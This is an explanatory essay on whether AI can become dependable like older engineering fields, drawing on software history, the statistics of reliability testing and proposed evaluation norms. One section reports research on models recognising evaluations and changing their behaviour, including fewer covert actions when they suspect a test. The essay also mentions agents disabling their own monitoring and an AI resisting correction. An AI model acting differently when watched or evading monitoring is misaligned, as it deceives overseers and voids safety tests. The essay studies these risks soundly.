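| How the field advances | Haphazardly, with much repetition | By pragmatic refinement | Scientifically |
| How people learn | Casually and unreliably | Through training in procedures | Through professional education |

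A craft becomes commercial production when demand grows large enough that makers need money, planning and repeatable methods. Production then runs into problems that its procedures can't solve, which creates a demand for science. Engineering emerges once the science is good enough to guide ordinary designs. Shaw placed software between craft and commercial production, with isolated examples of engineering. She concluded that it was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one.

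Shaw's model also accounts for McClure's complaint about last year's model. Engineers in mature fields spend most of their time on routine designs, adapting solutions that others have already worked out and recorded, but software developers treated most designs as new even when somebody had already solved the problem. Her later slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describe engineering as a way for ordinary people to do what once required virtuosos.

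The scheme is consistent with LeCun's view that practice usually comes before theory, and with Jordan's view that a discipline has to follow. It is less useful for prediction, because it doesn't specify how long a field will stay at one stage. In *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software* (2002), Shaw still found that software practice differed significantly from older forms of engineering.

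### Microsoft stops writing new code

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked machines running Microsoft's software. Worms are programs that spread between computers by themselves. A member of Microsoft's security response team recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the two had pushed the team "to the breaking point". Microsoft released Windows XP in autumn 2001, and within weeks an outside company found a flaw in it that another worm could have used.

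On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that security would now take precedence over features. He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity or the telephone. There was reason for scepticism because this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002). Cherry gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company.

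In February 2002, Microsoft's Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server product so that developers could take security training and begin reviewing the existing code (Cherry, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, 2002). A slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"* gives the number of programmers as 7,000. A month of their time is nearly 600 person-years. No law or engineering rule required Microsoft to spend that time, but Gates had warned employees that without trustworthy products, people wouldn't be willing or able to use the rest of the company's work.

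Microsoft then made the practices permanent in its Security Development Lifecycle. Developers take regular training, list how an attacker could abuse a design before they build it, and check the code for known kinds of mistake. The software must pass a final security review before release. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), product teams often criticised the process when the company extended it beyond Windows.

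It is hard to tell how well this worked. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned at the outset that progress in trustworthiness is harder to judge than performance or a list of features. Microsoft later counted 66 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, the first desktop version developed entirely under the new process, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP. The 45% fall is encouraging, but Microsoft did the counting, and the total depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Vista was also less popular than XP, so attackers had less reason to study it. The count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that lets a worm spread worldwide.

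In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was also present in the server product Microsoft had paused to review, and the review had missed it. But by 2012, security experts inside and outside the company said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* that Windows had become much harder to break into. Their judgement is probably better evidence than the counts, because it accounts for how much work an attack requires.

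### Error budgets

Gates's order depended on one executive deciding that the problems had become serious enough to require it. Google made a standing rule for a similar decision as part of site reliability engineering, its practice of having software engineers run its online services.

Each service gets an availability target, and its error budget, as O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains, is one minus that target. In a 30-day month, a service with a 99.9% target may be down for about 43 minutes, and one with a 99.99% target for about four. While some of the budget remains, developers may release new features as fast as they like. When it runs out, they stop releasing and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

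Developers normally gain from new features, while the people who run the service deal with the failures. Under an error budget, a failure can also block the developers' next release, so they have a reason to try a risky change on 1% of users first. If the budget counts failures by the share of users affected, a change that breaks the service for those users for an hour uses up 36 seconds of the budget instead of 60 minutes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the company has made the neglected task, reliability, measurable and tied it to the task that is already rewarded, releasing features.

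The rule also discourages too much reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* says a service should exceed its target, but not by much, because the extra effort could have gone into adding features or cutting costs. Someone whose phone connection works 99% of the time won't notice whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

An error budget needs managers who will enforce it. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* records a warning that developers may not accept a halt to releases for the rest of a quarter unless management strongly supports it. An error budget also suits only failures that a company can tolerate repeatedly. A half-hour outage in photo storage annoys users briefly, but permanently lost photos can't be recovered when the budget resets. A pacemaker manufacturer also can't measure failures across huge numbers of requests or withdraw a bad release within minutes,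 as Google can.

### The licence that nobody wanted

American states license engineers whose work affects public safety, such as those who approve the design of a bridge. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that states should also license people who build critical software, such as the systems that run power grids or dispatch ambulances. It began a campaign with other engineering bodies in 2007, and a national licensing exam in software engineering followed in 2013.

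Almost nobody took the exam. NCEES, the council that runs the exams, gave it five times to a total of 81 candidates, in a country with more than a million software developers. Only 19 registered for the April 2018 session. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and the council dropped the exam after April 2019.

The official reason was low demand, which arose because most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a programmer at a software company gained little from a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, also opposed licensing on principle. It decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. A licensing exam tests whether candidates know the field's established methods, and the association doubted that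 software had enough of them. By contrast, when Canadian provinces restricted engineering practice after the Quebec Bridge collapse, structural engineers already had a large body of agreed methods that an exam could cover.

### Did software become a mature field?

The case for maturity is strongest for products that many people use. Randell observed in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the industry selling ready-made software, which did not exist at the time of Garmisch, has been very successful. Developers of such products can learn from millions of users and improve the same program for decades, much as Perlis and Kinslow wanted. Operators of a large online service can specify its availability and predict it fairly well from past performance. Regulators also certify aircraft software, although the 737 MAX shows that certification can fail.

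Randell, however, thinks that some large systems built for a single customer still suffer from problems much like those of 1968. Their developers are often doing something for the first time, so they have no record of failures to predict from. Shaw expects more than good products from an engineering field. Her criteria in InfoQ's *Software* (2015) include codified knowledge that shapes designs and analysis that predicts how the finished system will behave, but most software teams still find out how a program behaves by running it.

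Software has many mature practices, but outside a few regulated industries nobody has to use them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Software companies had known for years to send a change to a small share of machines first, but CrowdStrike hadn't done so with this kind of update. If it had started with 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

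## Does the comparison with older engineering hold for AI?

There are several reasons to doubt that AI will become dependable in the way that boilers, bridges and aircraft did, though some are much better than others. One is that people often can't agree on what an AI model that answers any question and takes many kinds of action should have done. By contrast, anyone could see that 8.5 million crashed computers were a failure, even without a specification.

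### Products without a complete specification

A bridge designer can write down the loads and winds the bridge must withstand, and an inspector can check the design against that list. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers generally can't write a formal design specification for a machine learning model. They give it examples instead, and it may learn something other than what they meant. The survey cites an analysis of car software which found that about 40% of software safety methods don't apply to such models.

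Most methods from older engineering fields apply to AI, and specifications in those fields were also incomplete. Engineers agreed on a wind load for British railway bridges only after the Tay Bridge fell. An AI developer can also write a partial specification for one use. A shop can't define the right reply to every customer, but it can require that its agent never refund more than the customer paid, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that limit whatever the model does.

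A company that sells a general-purpose model has a harder time specifying what the model must do, because it doesn't know whether a buyer will use it for refunds, tax advice or running a crane. The lack of a specification is a strong argument against certifying a model for every use, but a much weaker one against certifying a product built on it.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a radio from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because a single parameter doesn't work or fail on its own. Developers know the value of every parameter, but they usually can't tell whether a given behaviour comes from a few parameters, the training data or the training procedure. Mohseni and colleagues describe a technique that showed, reassuringly, that a steering network relied on lane markings, road edges and parked cars. But they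 found that designers mainly use such techniques to improve networks, and seldom to support a safety assessment.

Ordinary software has some of the same trouble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that older engineering relies on continuity. A bridge that holds a 50-ton lorry will hold a 40-ton one, so engineers can establish a safety margin by testing it with more weight than it will ever carry. Software has no such margin because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, rather than when some identifiable stress gets too high. A refund agent that handles a $500 claim correctly may still fail on a $400 claim with different wording.

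AI is probably worse than ordinary software in this respect, since a programmer can at least read ordinary code and work out what one part of it does. But software already compared poorly with bridges long before anyone built a large language model.

### How much testing can show

If nobody can derive a system's reliability from its parts, the obvious alternative is to test the whole system. Suppose it fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

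(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is why 300 refund requests without a mistake put the failure rate below about 1%. For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours. To show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If one failure occurred during the test, the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

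Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as the requirement in the earlier calculation. They found that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They added that such systems usually cost too much for a tester to run more than ten copies.

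Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the system improves as testing goes on, but the gains shrink because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs to the point where the programs would meet the flight requirement. By their projection, finding the last fault alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

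Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person with no other information should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the system will run for a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that before the test began.

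These limits matter much less for modest targets. A shop that would accept one wrong refund in a thousand can test for that in an afternoon if it has 3,000 past requests with known answers. Butler and Finelli themselves found that testing can work for a system that rarely handles inputs, as long as the tester can run through them quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), Butler and Finelli added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the method used to mark the answers can recognise a failure. Butler and Finelli also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish.

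### Evidence that expires

Developers replace AI models within months. Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 copies of a model day and night for six months without a serious failure. That is about 44 million hours, enough to show that the model has fewer than one serious failure in about 15 million hours. When the vendor then replaces the model, the next one starts with no record of its own.

How far the old evidence applies to a new model depends on how similar the two models are, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A developer's good record helps less than people might expect. If all ten products from one development method have met their target, and you knew nothing about the method beforehand, the estimated chance that the next will do so is 11/12. That leaves an 8%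 chance that it will miss the target, even if it is as similar to the first ten as they were to one another.

AI has one advantage over aircraft, which is that it can accumulate operating hours faster. A provider that runs a million copies of a model at once would pass three billion hours in just over four months, so a popular model could build up an enormous record before the provider retires it. But the customers would be doing the testing, and the record would be useful only if somebody noticed the failures.

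### Copies that fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a refund agent used by a thousand shops may start making the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, gives an example from self-driving cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. The company's remote operators, who help cars in difficulty, appear to have been overwhelmed because so many cars needed help at once.

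Mass-produced machines have always been at risk of design flaws that affect every copy, as happened with the Comet and the 737 MAX. Such flaws can stay hidden for a long time. In June 2020 an Airbus A330 landing in Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. That fault had not appeared in more than 8.7 million previous flights with the same software. However, a shared design also allows one investigation to lead to a repair for every copy, and an AI provider can withdraw a model much faster than an airline can modify its fleet.

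Having separately written programs check one another helps less than it should, as Leveson warned. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment she ran with John Knight, in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that systems can fail together more often than chance predicts because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of refund requests are confusing, and each of two agents fails on 7% of those and on none of the rest. Each agent then fails on 0.07% of all requests. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one request in two million. Because both struggle with the same requests, they fail together on about one in 20,000, a hundred times as often. Two AI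 models trained on much the same text probably have difficulty with many of the same requests.

### Systems that detect a test

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the more aware models were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took against their instructions.

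Older engineering fields have also produced systems that perform better in tests than in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust of moving cars, and European regulators later added road tests.

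AI testers can copy this by running an agent on live requests while a person makes the actual payments. This would test ordinary refunds well, but it is much harder to do for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent getting the chance to disable its own monitoring, because testers have to stage them and the staging leaves clues that it is a test. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deceptive software on purpose, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge people. A model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and there may be no specific line of code responsible for investigators to find.

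### What else engineers rely on

If no test can establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, aviation must be relying on something else. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the software certification rules of the time, somewhat harshly, as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the software met it. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, lowering the requirement to something testable or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and they liked neither.

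Littlewood and Strigini recommended several things to supplement testing:

- designs simple enough to analyse;
- small changes from systems that already have a good record;
- mathematical proofs that a design has particular properties;
- separate safety systems, so that no single program has to be almost perfect.

None of these was a complete answer. A proof, for instance, applies to a description of the system, and the description can be wrong.

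Large AI models do badly on the first three. They are among the most complicated things anyone has built, a new one may differ greatly from the last, and proof methods still don't scale to them. Separate safety systems carry over to AI much better. Under British nuclear guidance, a plant's designers had to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and get any further reliability they needed from other parts of the plant.

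The shop could do the same. If its agent tries to empty the account once in 10,000 requests, and a separate check misses one such attempt in 10,000, the account empties once in 100 million requests, provided the agent and the check fail independently. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support each of the first two figures, but would not show that the failures are independent. A spending limit in ordinary code comes much closer to being independent of the agent than a second copy of the same model does.

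### Can AI become reliable without a theory?

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of rigour, which can help identify what is missing. Conceptual rigour means clear terms, such as an agreed meaning for "intelligence". Epistemic rigour produces scientific knowledge, which requires reproducible results, predictions that hold in new conditions, and explanations. Operational rigour makes systems work dependably in practice through testing, monitoring and sound design.

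In aeronautics, operational rigour keeps a machine within limits that theory has already set. Nguyen argues that in AI this rigour substitutes for theory, because developers have little else to constrain a system's behaviour. They can also train models directly on the measures they care about, so performance improves quickly without much understanding. The field does have a few predictive laws, such as scaling laws, which forecast a model's average error at the end of training from its size, data and computing power. But scaling laws don't predict which requests the model will get wrong.

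Medicine is Nguyen's main example of reliable practice with partial theory. Like anaesthetics, it fits LeCun's view that practice can come before theory, but medicine has had an advantage over AI because human bodies change very little from one decade to the next. Doctors can still learn something about today's patients from a 1990 trial, whereas an AI trial as long as those of the 1990s would outlast several generations of models.

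Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the goals that people intend. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that a powerful model will never do something catastrophic means accounting for situations that no test included. Nguyen thinks this requires clear concepts and scientific understanding. On this account, the refund agent could become dependable through trial and error, but a system able to help design biological weapons could not safely do so. Many real systems fall between the two, and Nguyen's framework doesn't establish where trial and error stops being enough.

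### The dispute over ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, make the best-known case for relying on ordinary methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the gradual adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product, with a "big gap" between the two.

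Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and regulators want evidence first. That delay gives people time to find failures while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect customers and regulators to punish careless companies. Uber and Cruise, for example, gave up their self-driving car programmes after serious accidents. They present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

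For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning many separate defences so that no single failure is decisive. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. The recommendation of resilience is close to Littlewood and Strigini's advice about separate safety systems, applied to a whole society.

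In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers can't rely on learning from failure, as they normally do, when they build AI much more capable than people. Such an AI could defeat any attempt to correct it, so the method of control has to work the first time it matters. They say that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the results well enough to control what the systems will end up pursuing. They compare the problem with launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after it leaves, running a nuclear reactor, and defending a computer against attackers, and they note that experts still fail at all three. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superhuman AI worldwide.

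Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI is an engineering problem, but the comparison makes them pessimistic. De Havilland was a competent company that tested the Comet for metal fatigue, and it still got it wrong. It could learn from the wreckage because the crashes killed only the people on board, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failure of advanced AI could kill everyone.

The dispute depends largely on whether there will be useful warnings. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, and systems that have them cause small failures before large ones, people can improve their defences as they did with steamboats. But if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise, a long record of safe use is little evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable.

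Slow adoption also protects people only when adoption needs someone's approval. It works well for a hospital buying a diagnostic system, and much less well for a developer that uses a new model in its own laboratory. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project concentrates on the developer's case. It expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years, and to become so capable that current judgements about their limits no longer matter. If that happened, slow adoption by hospitals would be largely irrelevant. We can't use the history of boilers to determine whether it will happen, because that depends on the pace of AI research.

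Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the two sides hold contradictory worldviews, each of which can seem true by definition to the people who hold it. This is probably right about the extremes but less true of the next few years, because the two views lead to different predictions about whether failures will stay small and whether careful customers will catch them.

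### The fields that never matured

Boilers, bridges and aircraft are a biased sample, because people cite them as examples of technologies that became dependable. Such examples would exist whether 90% of dangerous technologies matured or only 10% did. Their histories can suggest how a field becomes dependable, but not how likely a new field is to do so.

Rigid airships are an example from the other group. In the 1920s the British government built one, the R101, in competition with a private company's R100. Officials issued its certificate of airworthiness shortly before it left for India in October 1930. It crashed in France the next morning, killing 48 people. A thorough public inquiry reported in 1931. Airships had competition, certification, investigation and experienced engineers, much as aeroplanes did. But Britain gave them up, and after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, passenger services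 ended elsewhere too. Inquiries look decisive in the history of aeroplanes, but they clearly weren't sufficient for airships.

The historical record also has a survivorship bias. People can study only the technological failures that left someone alive to record them, so the absence of a worse failure from the record is no evidence that one can't occur.

Airships also suggest an outcome between maturity and disaster, since long-distance air travel became dependable with a different machine, the airplane. Carchidi expects something similar for AI in safety-critical work, and proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He thinks the systems that eventually meet the standard of aircraft and nuclear plants may differ so much from today's machine learning that people will regard them as a new kind of AI.

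## Which engineering norms have been proposed for AI?

Carchidi's hybrids would take years to build, and companies are already giving work to today's agents. Researchers and engineers have proposed rules for every stage of AI research and development, from writing a paper to releasing a product. Most come from older engineering fields, and few are supported by much evidence from AI yet.

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to decide about 20,000 refund requests a month. A vendor's researchers build the agent, the airline tests it, and managers decide whether it may pay customers without staff approval. The figures are invented, but the procedures are real proposals.

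### Research papers

The vendor's researchers report that a new version decides 93% of 1,000 past requests correctly, up from 88%. They made three changes at once: a newer model, a step in which the agent plans before acting, and a tool for searching the fare rules. They can find out which change helped by running an ablation, in which they remove one part at a time and measure again.

| Version | Correct decisions |
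|---|---|
| All three changes | 93% |
| Without the planning step | 93% |
| Without the fare-rule search | 89% |
| With the older model | 92% |

The search tool apparently accounts for most of the gain. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often propose many tweaks without an ablation study, so readers can't tell where an improvement came from. They cited work on language models which found that gains researchers had credited to new designs came from better tuning of the settings. That work is good evidence that such checks can correct a field's mistakes.

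But ablation can mislead when parts overlap in function. If the planning step and the newer model both help the agent with complicated requests, removing either one may barely affect its performance, while removing both would make it much worse. Testing every combination of three parts requires eight versions of the system, and ten parts require 1,024. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computing power.

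Researchers can also report results for each type of input. Suppose the agent is right on 97% of the 900 ordinary requests but only 57% of the 100 that involve unusual fares, such as bereavement discounts. Its overall accuracy is still 93%. Saria and Subbaswamy recommended measuring the groups that matter and, if nobody knows which those are, letting software cluster the data to find regions with few examples. Small groups give imprecise results, however, and with 100 requests the 57% could easily be off by ten points.

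Repeating an experiment shows how much its result varies by chance. If five runs with different random starting points score 93%, 91%, 94%, 90% and 92%, the average is 92%, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus two points, so a rival's score of 91% would not be clearly worse. A paper should also state how many settings were tried, because reporting only the best of many inflates the score, as it does on leaderboards. The main objection to repetition is that few groups can afford to train a large model five times.

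Rahimi's "simple experiments" take less work. The vendor could take 200 requests that the agent handles correctly, change "cancel my ticket" to "I won't be flying", and change nothing else. If accuracy falls, the wording is responsible. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a study that found a similar weakness in how language models of the time handled word endings. They argue that such work can be illuminating even without a new algorithm. However, the findings may not apply to the next model, which may have different weaknesses.

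### Evaluation

The airline now has to test the agent for itself. Rabanser and colleagues make four recommendations:

- benchmarks should run agents repeatedly, under changing conditions;
- developers should optimise agents for reliability as well as capability;
- reliability results should help to decide whether an agent enters service;
- agents that act with less supervision should meet stricter requirements.

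To follow the advice on benchmarks, the airline could take 600 past requests and run each one five times as written, five times with different wording, once with a faulty payment system and once with renamed fields in the booking database. That makes 7,200 runs, or $2,160 at 30 cents each. Finding the right answer to each request may cost more, since staff would need 100 hours at ten minutes per request.

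Rabanser and colleagues propose replacing the fixed list of cases with a program that generates new ones, partly so that agents can't look up the answers online. They also want testers to repeat the tests periodically, because databases and tools change after release. Their study is the best evidence for the method, since it found sensitivity to rewording that a single run would have missed. But a generator produces only the kinds of variation that its designers thought of. The researchers also warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

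In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) focus on whether a test predicts what happens outside the laboratory. Drawing on medicine, transport and other fields, they recommend measuring performance in real use, continuing to revise the measures, and funding institutions that can do this work. They report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with a system.

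They propose a loop in which observations after release inform the next round of tests before release. In one of their examples, users often misunderstand AI-generated code that works, so testers can add a test of whether people can follow it. Similarly, the airline might discover that customers misread correct refusals and call the help desk anyway. Its next test would then include people reading the agent's replies.

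The evidence comes from older fields. After American doctors and patients reported side effects of COVID-19 vaccines to a national database, officials found heart inflammation among young males, issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Car safety improved as regulators changed what they measured. They focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its occupants and, later in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists.

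Generative AI is hard to test this way because it has no single use, gives different answers to the same question, and may affect people through conversations that last for months. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and suggest starting with the riskiest uses, such as medicine and law. Such testing would also be expensive. In 2022, one run of a broad language-model benchmark called HELM on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees to model providers and used about 20,000 hours on graphics chips. A researcher could run an older language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours.

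### A supervised exam for models

Before choosing a vendor, the airline might want a ranking of models that nobody could have prepared for. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose to test AI models roughly as exam boards test students, with secret questions, identical conditions and supervision. Their platform, PeerBench, has a working prototype. A test goes through these steps:

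1. A contributor writes a private test with a program that scores the answers, and registers a digital fingerprint of both so that any later change would show.
2. The platform puts the test to every registered model once.
3. At least three reviewers see random portions of the test and rate it from −1 to 2.
4. The platform gives the test a weight based on its ratings and the contributor's reputation.
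5. It later retires the test, publishes it along with the models' answers, and never uses it for scores again.

A model's score is the weighted average of its results. Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit and lose it for cheating.

A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality plus 0.3 times its contributor's reputation. Reputation is capped at 2, and the weight can't fall below zero. Even a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 therefore gets a weight of 0.25 if its contributor has the maximum reputation. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the final consensus, so one who correctly spots a flaw that the others miss would lose by reporting it. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change and ask for more research on the incentives.

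Differences in when models are tested are harder to fix. The fairest comparison would give all models the same secret questions at the same time and then discard the questions. But this requires a constant supply of good questions, makes developers wait for the next exam, and makes it hard to compare models that took different exams. The prototype therefore mainly tests models on request. It sends the questions to the model's own provider, which could keep them and train its next model on them. The sealed testing environment that Wohnig and colleagues call for would prevent this.

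The PeerBench proposal also answers several objections. Because researchers learn a great deal from public benchmarks, PeerBench would supplement them and make retired questions available for practice. A rotating board from several institutions would guard against bias in secret questions. Modest fees and public money could cover the cost. The proposal accepts that feedback would be slower. So far, the case for PeerBench rests on its design and on experience with human exams. It would be more persuasive if the prototype's rankings predicted performance in actual use better than existing leaderboards do.

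The airline would not learn much about refunds from a general ranking anyway. But it can borrow the method by keeping its own test requests secret from the vendor and replacing some of them every quarter.

### Designing for failure

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argued that training a model to make few errors on average is enough for choosing which news story to show, but not for diagnosing patients or sentencing prisoners. The training data may not resemble the cases the model is used on, and a model with a low average error can still harm the few people affected by its mistakes. Varshney took four strategies from safety engineering and looked for equivalents in machine learning.

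| Strategy | Older example | Machine learning equivalent | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can interpret, using only features that cause the outcome | It has no means of paying any card except the one the customer used |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its expected load | A model chosen for its worst case | It has to cope with a week of storms |
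| Safe failure | A fuse, or the safety valve on a boiler | A model that can decline to answer | It passes doubtful requests to staff |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warnings | Software that guides non-specialists; open code and data | Staff audit 200 decisions a month |

Safety reserves can change which agent the airline should buy. Suppose agent X gets 2% of requests wrong in an ordinary week and 12% when storms cancel hundreds of flights, while agent Y gets 3% and 5% wrong. If one week in 20 is stormy, X has the lower average error rate, 2.5% against 3.1%. Varshney's approach compares each agent with the best achievable error rate in each condition, say 2% in ordinary weeks and 4% in stormy ones. At worst, X's error rate is three times the best achievable rate and Y's is 1.5 times, so the airline should choose Y.

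Declining uncertain cases, a form of safe failure, doesn't prevent every error. A model that sorts cases into two groups is usually least confident near the boundary between them, so developers set it to decline those cases. But a request unlike anything in the training data can fall far from the boundary, where the model's confidence will be high but unjustified. Varshney therefore recommends that people always examine rare combinations of features. Mohseni and colleagues add that the probabilities a complex network outputs don't fully represent its uncertainty, so they can't guarantee a warning of an error.

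Mohseni and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers and sorted their techniques into strategies like these, so designers have many options. The review doesn't establish that systems using more of these techniques have fewer accidents. The main objection is to relying on interpretable models, which Varshney accepted may be less accurate. Nobody can yet interpret a large language model well enough to rule out a hazard, so an airline that wants to use one has to seek inherent safety by restricting what the agent can do.

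### Listing the hazards

The American armed forces introduced failure modes and effects analysis in the late 1940s. A team lists the ways in which each part of a system could fail, then works out the cause, the consequences, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. In their review of September 2026, Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI by looking for failures at four levels. Applied to the airline, it might produce this:

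| Level | Possible failure | How staff would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The agent relies on last year's fare rules | The rule it cites isn't in the current rulebook | Software checks every citation |
| Operational loop | A payment times out, and the agent pays again | Two payments appear for one booking | The payment system blocks the second |
| Conduct | The agent changes a booking without permission | The action isn't on its list of permitted actions | A separate program refuses the action |
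| Network and governance | A second agent approves the first one's mistakes | The two agents never disagree | The checking agent sees the original documents |

Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. This can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The method can also miss accidents in which every part does its job. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. For such cases, Leveson developed a different form of hazard analysis, in which analysts start from harmful actions and work out how the whole system could allow them.

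The next step in current practice, as Pan and colleagues present it, is accelerated testing, in which testers make failures happen sooner. The airline could run a month's requests in a day, feed the agent misleading documents, or make its tools fail. Engineers who heat an electronic component to age it faster often have a formula that converts hours in the oven into years of ordinary use. Nobody has such a formula for misleading documents, so testers can learn what goes wrong and whether the safeguards work, but not how often failures will happen in service.

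Pan and colleagues consider their recommended controls on agents' information, memory and actions to be sound engineering, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how much these controls improve reliability in practice. They think the field needs data on failures more than another classification of them.

### Checklists and readiness levels

In 2017, Breck and colleagues at Google published the ML Test Score, a set of 28 tests in four groups covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team that scores 6 for data, 5 for model development, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore gets a final score of 1, and can raise it only by improving its monitoring.

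Breck and colleagues tried the checklist with 36 teams at Google and found that it helped even experienced teams, mainly by revealing things they had missed. This is some evidence that a checklist finds gaps, but it doesn't show whether high-scoring systems fail less. The tests also date from a time when most teams trained their own models. The airline's vendor rents a language model from another company and can't inspect its training data, so it couldn't run some of the tests.

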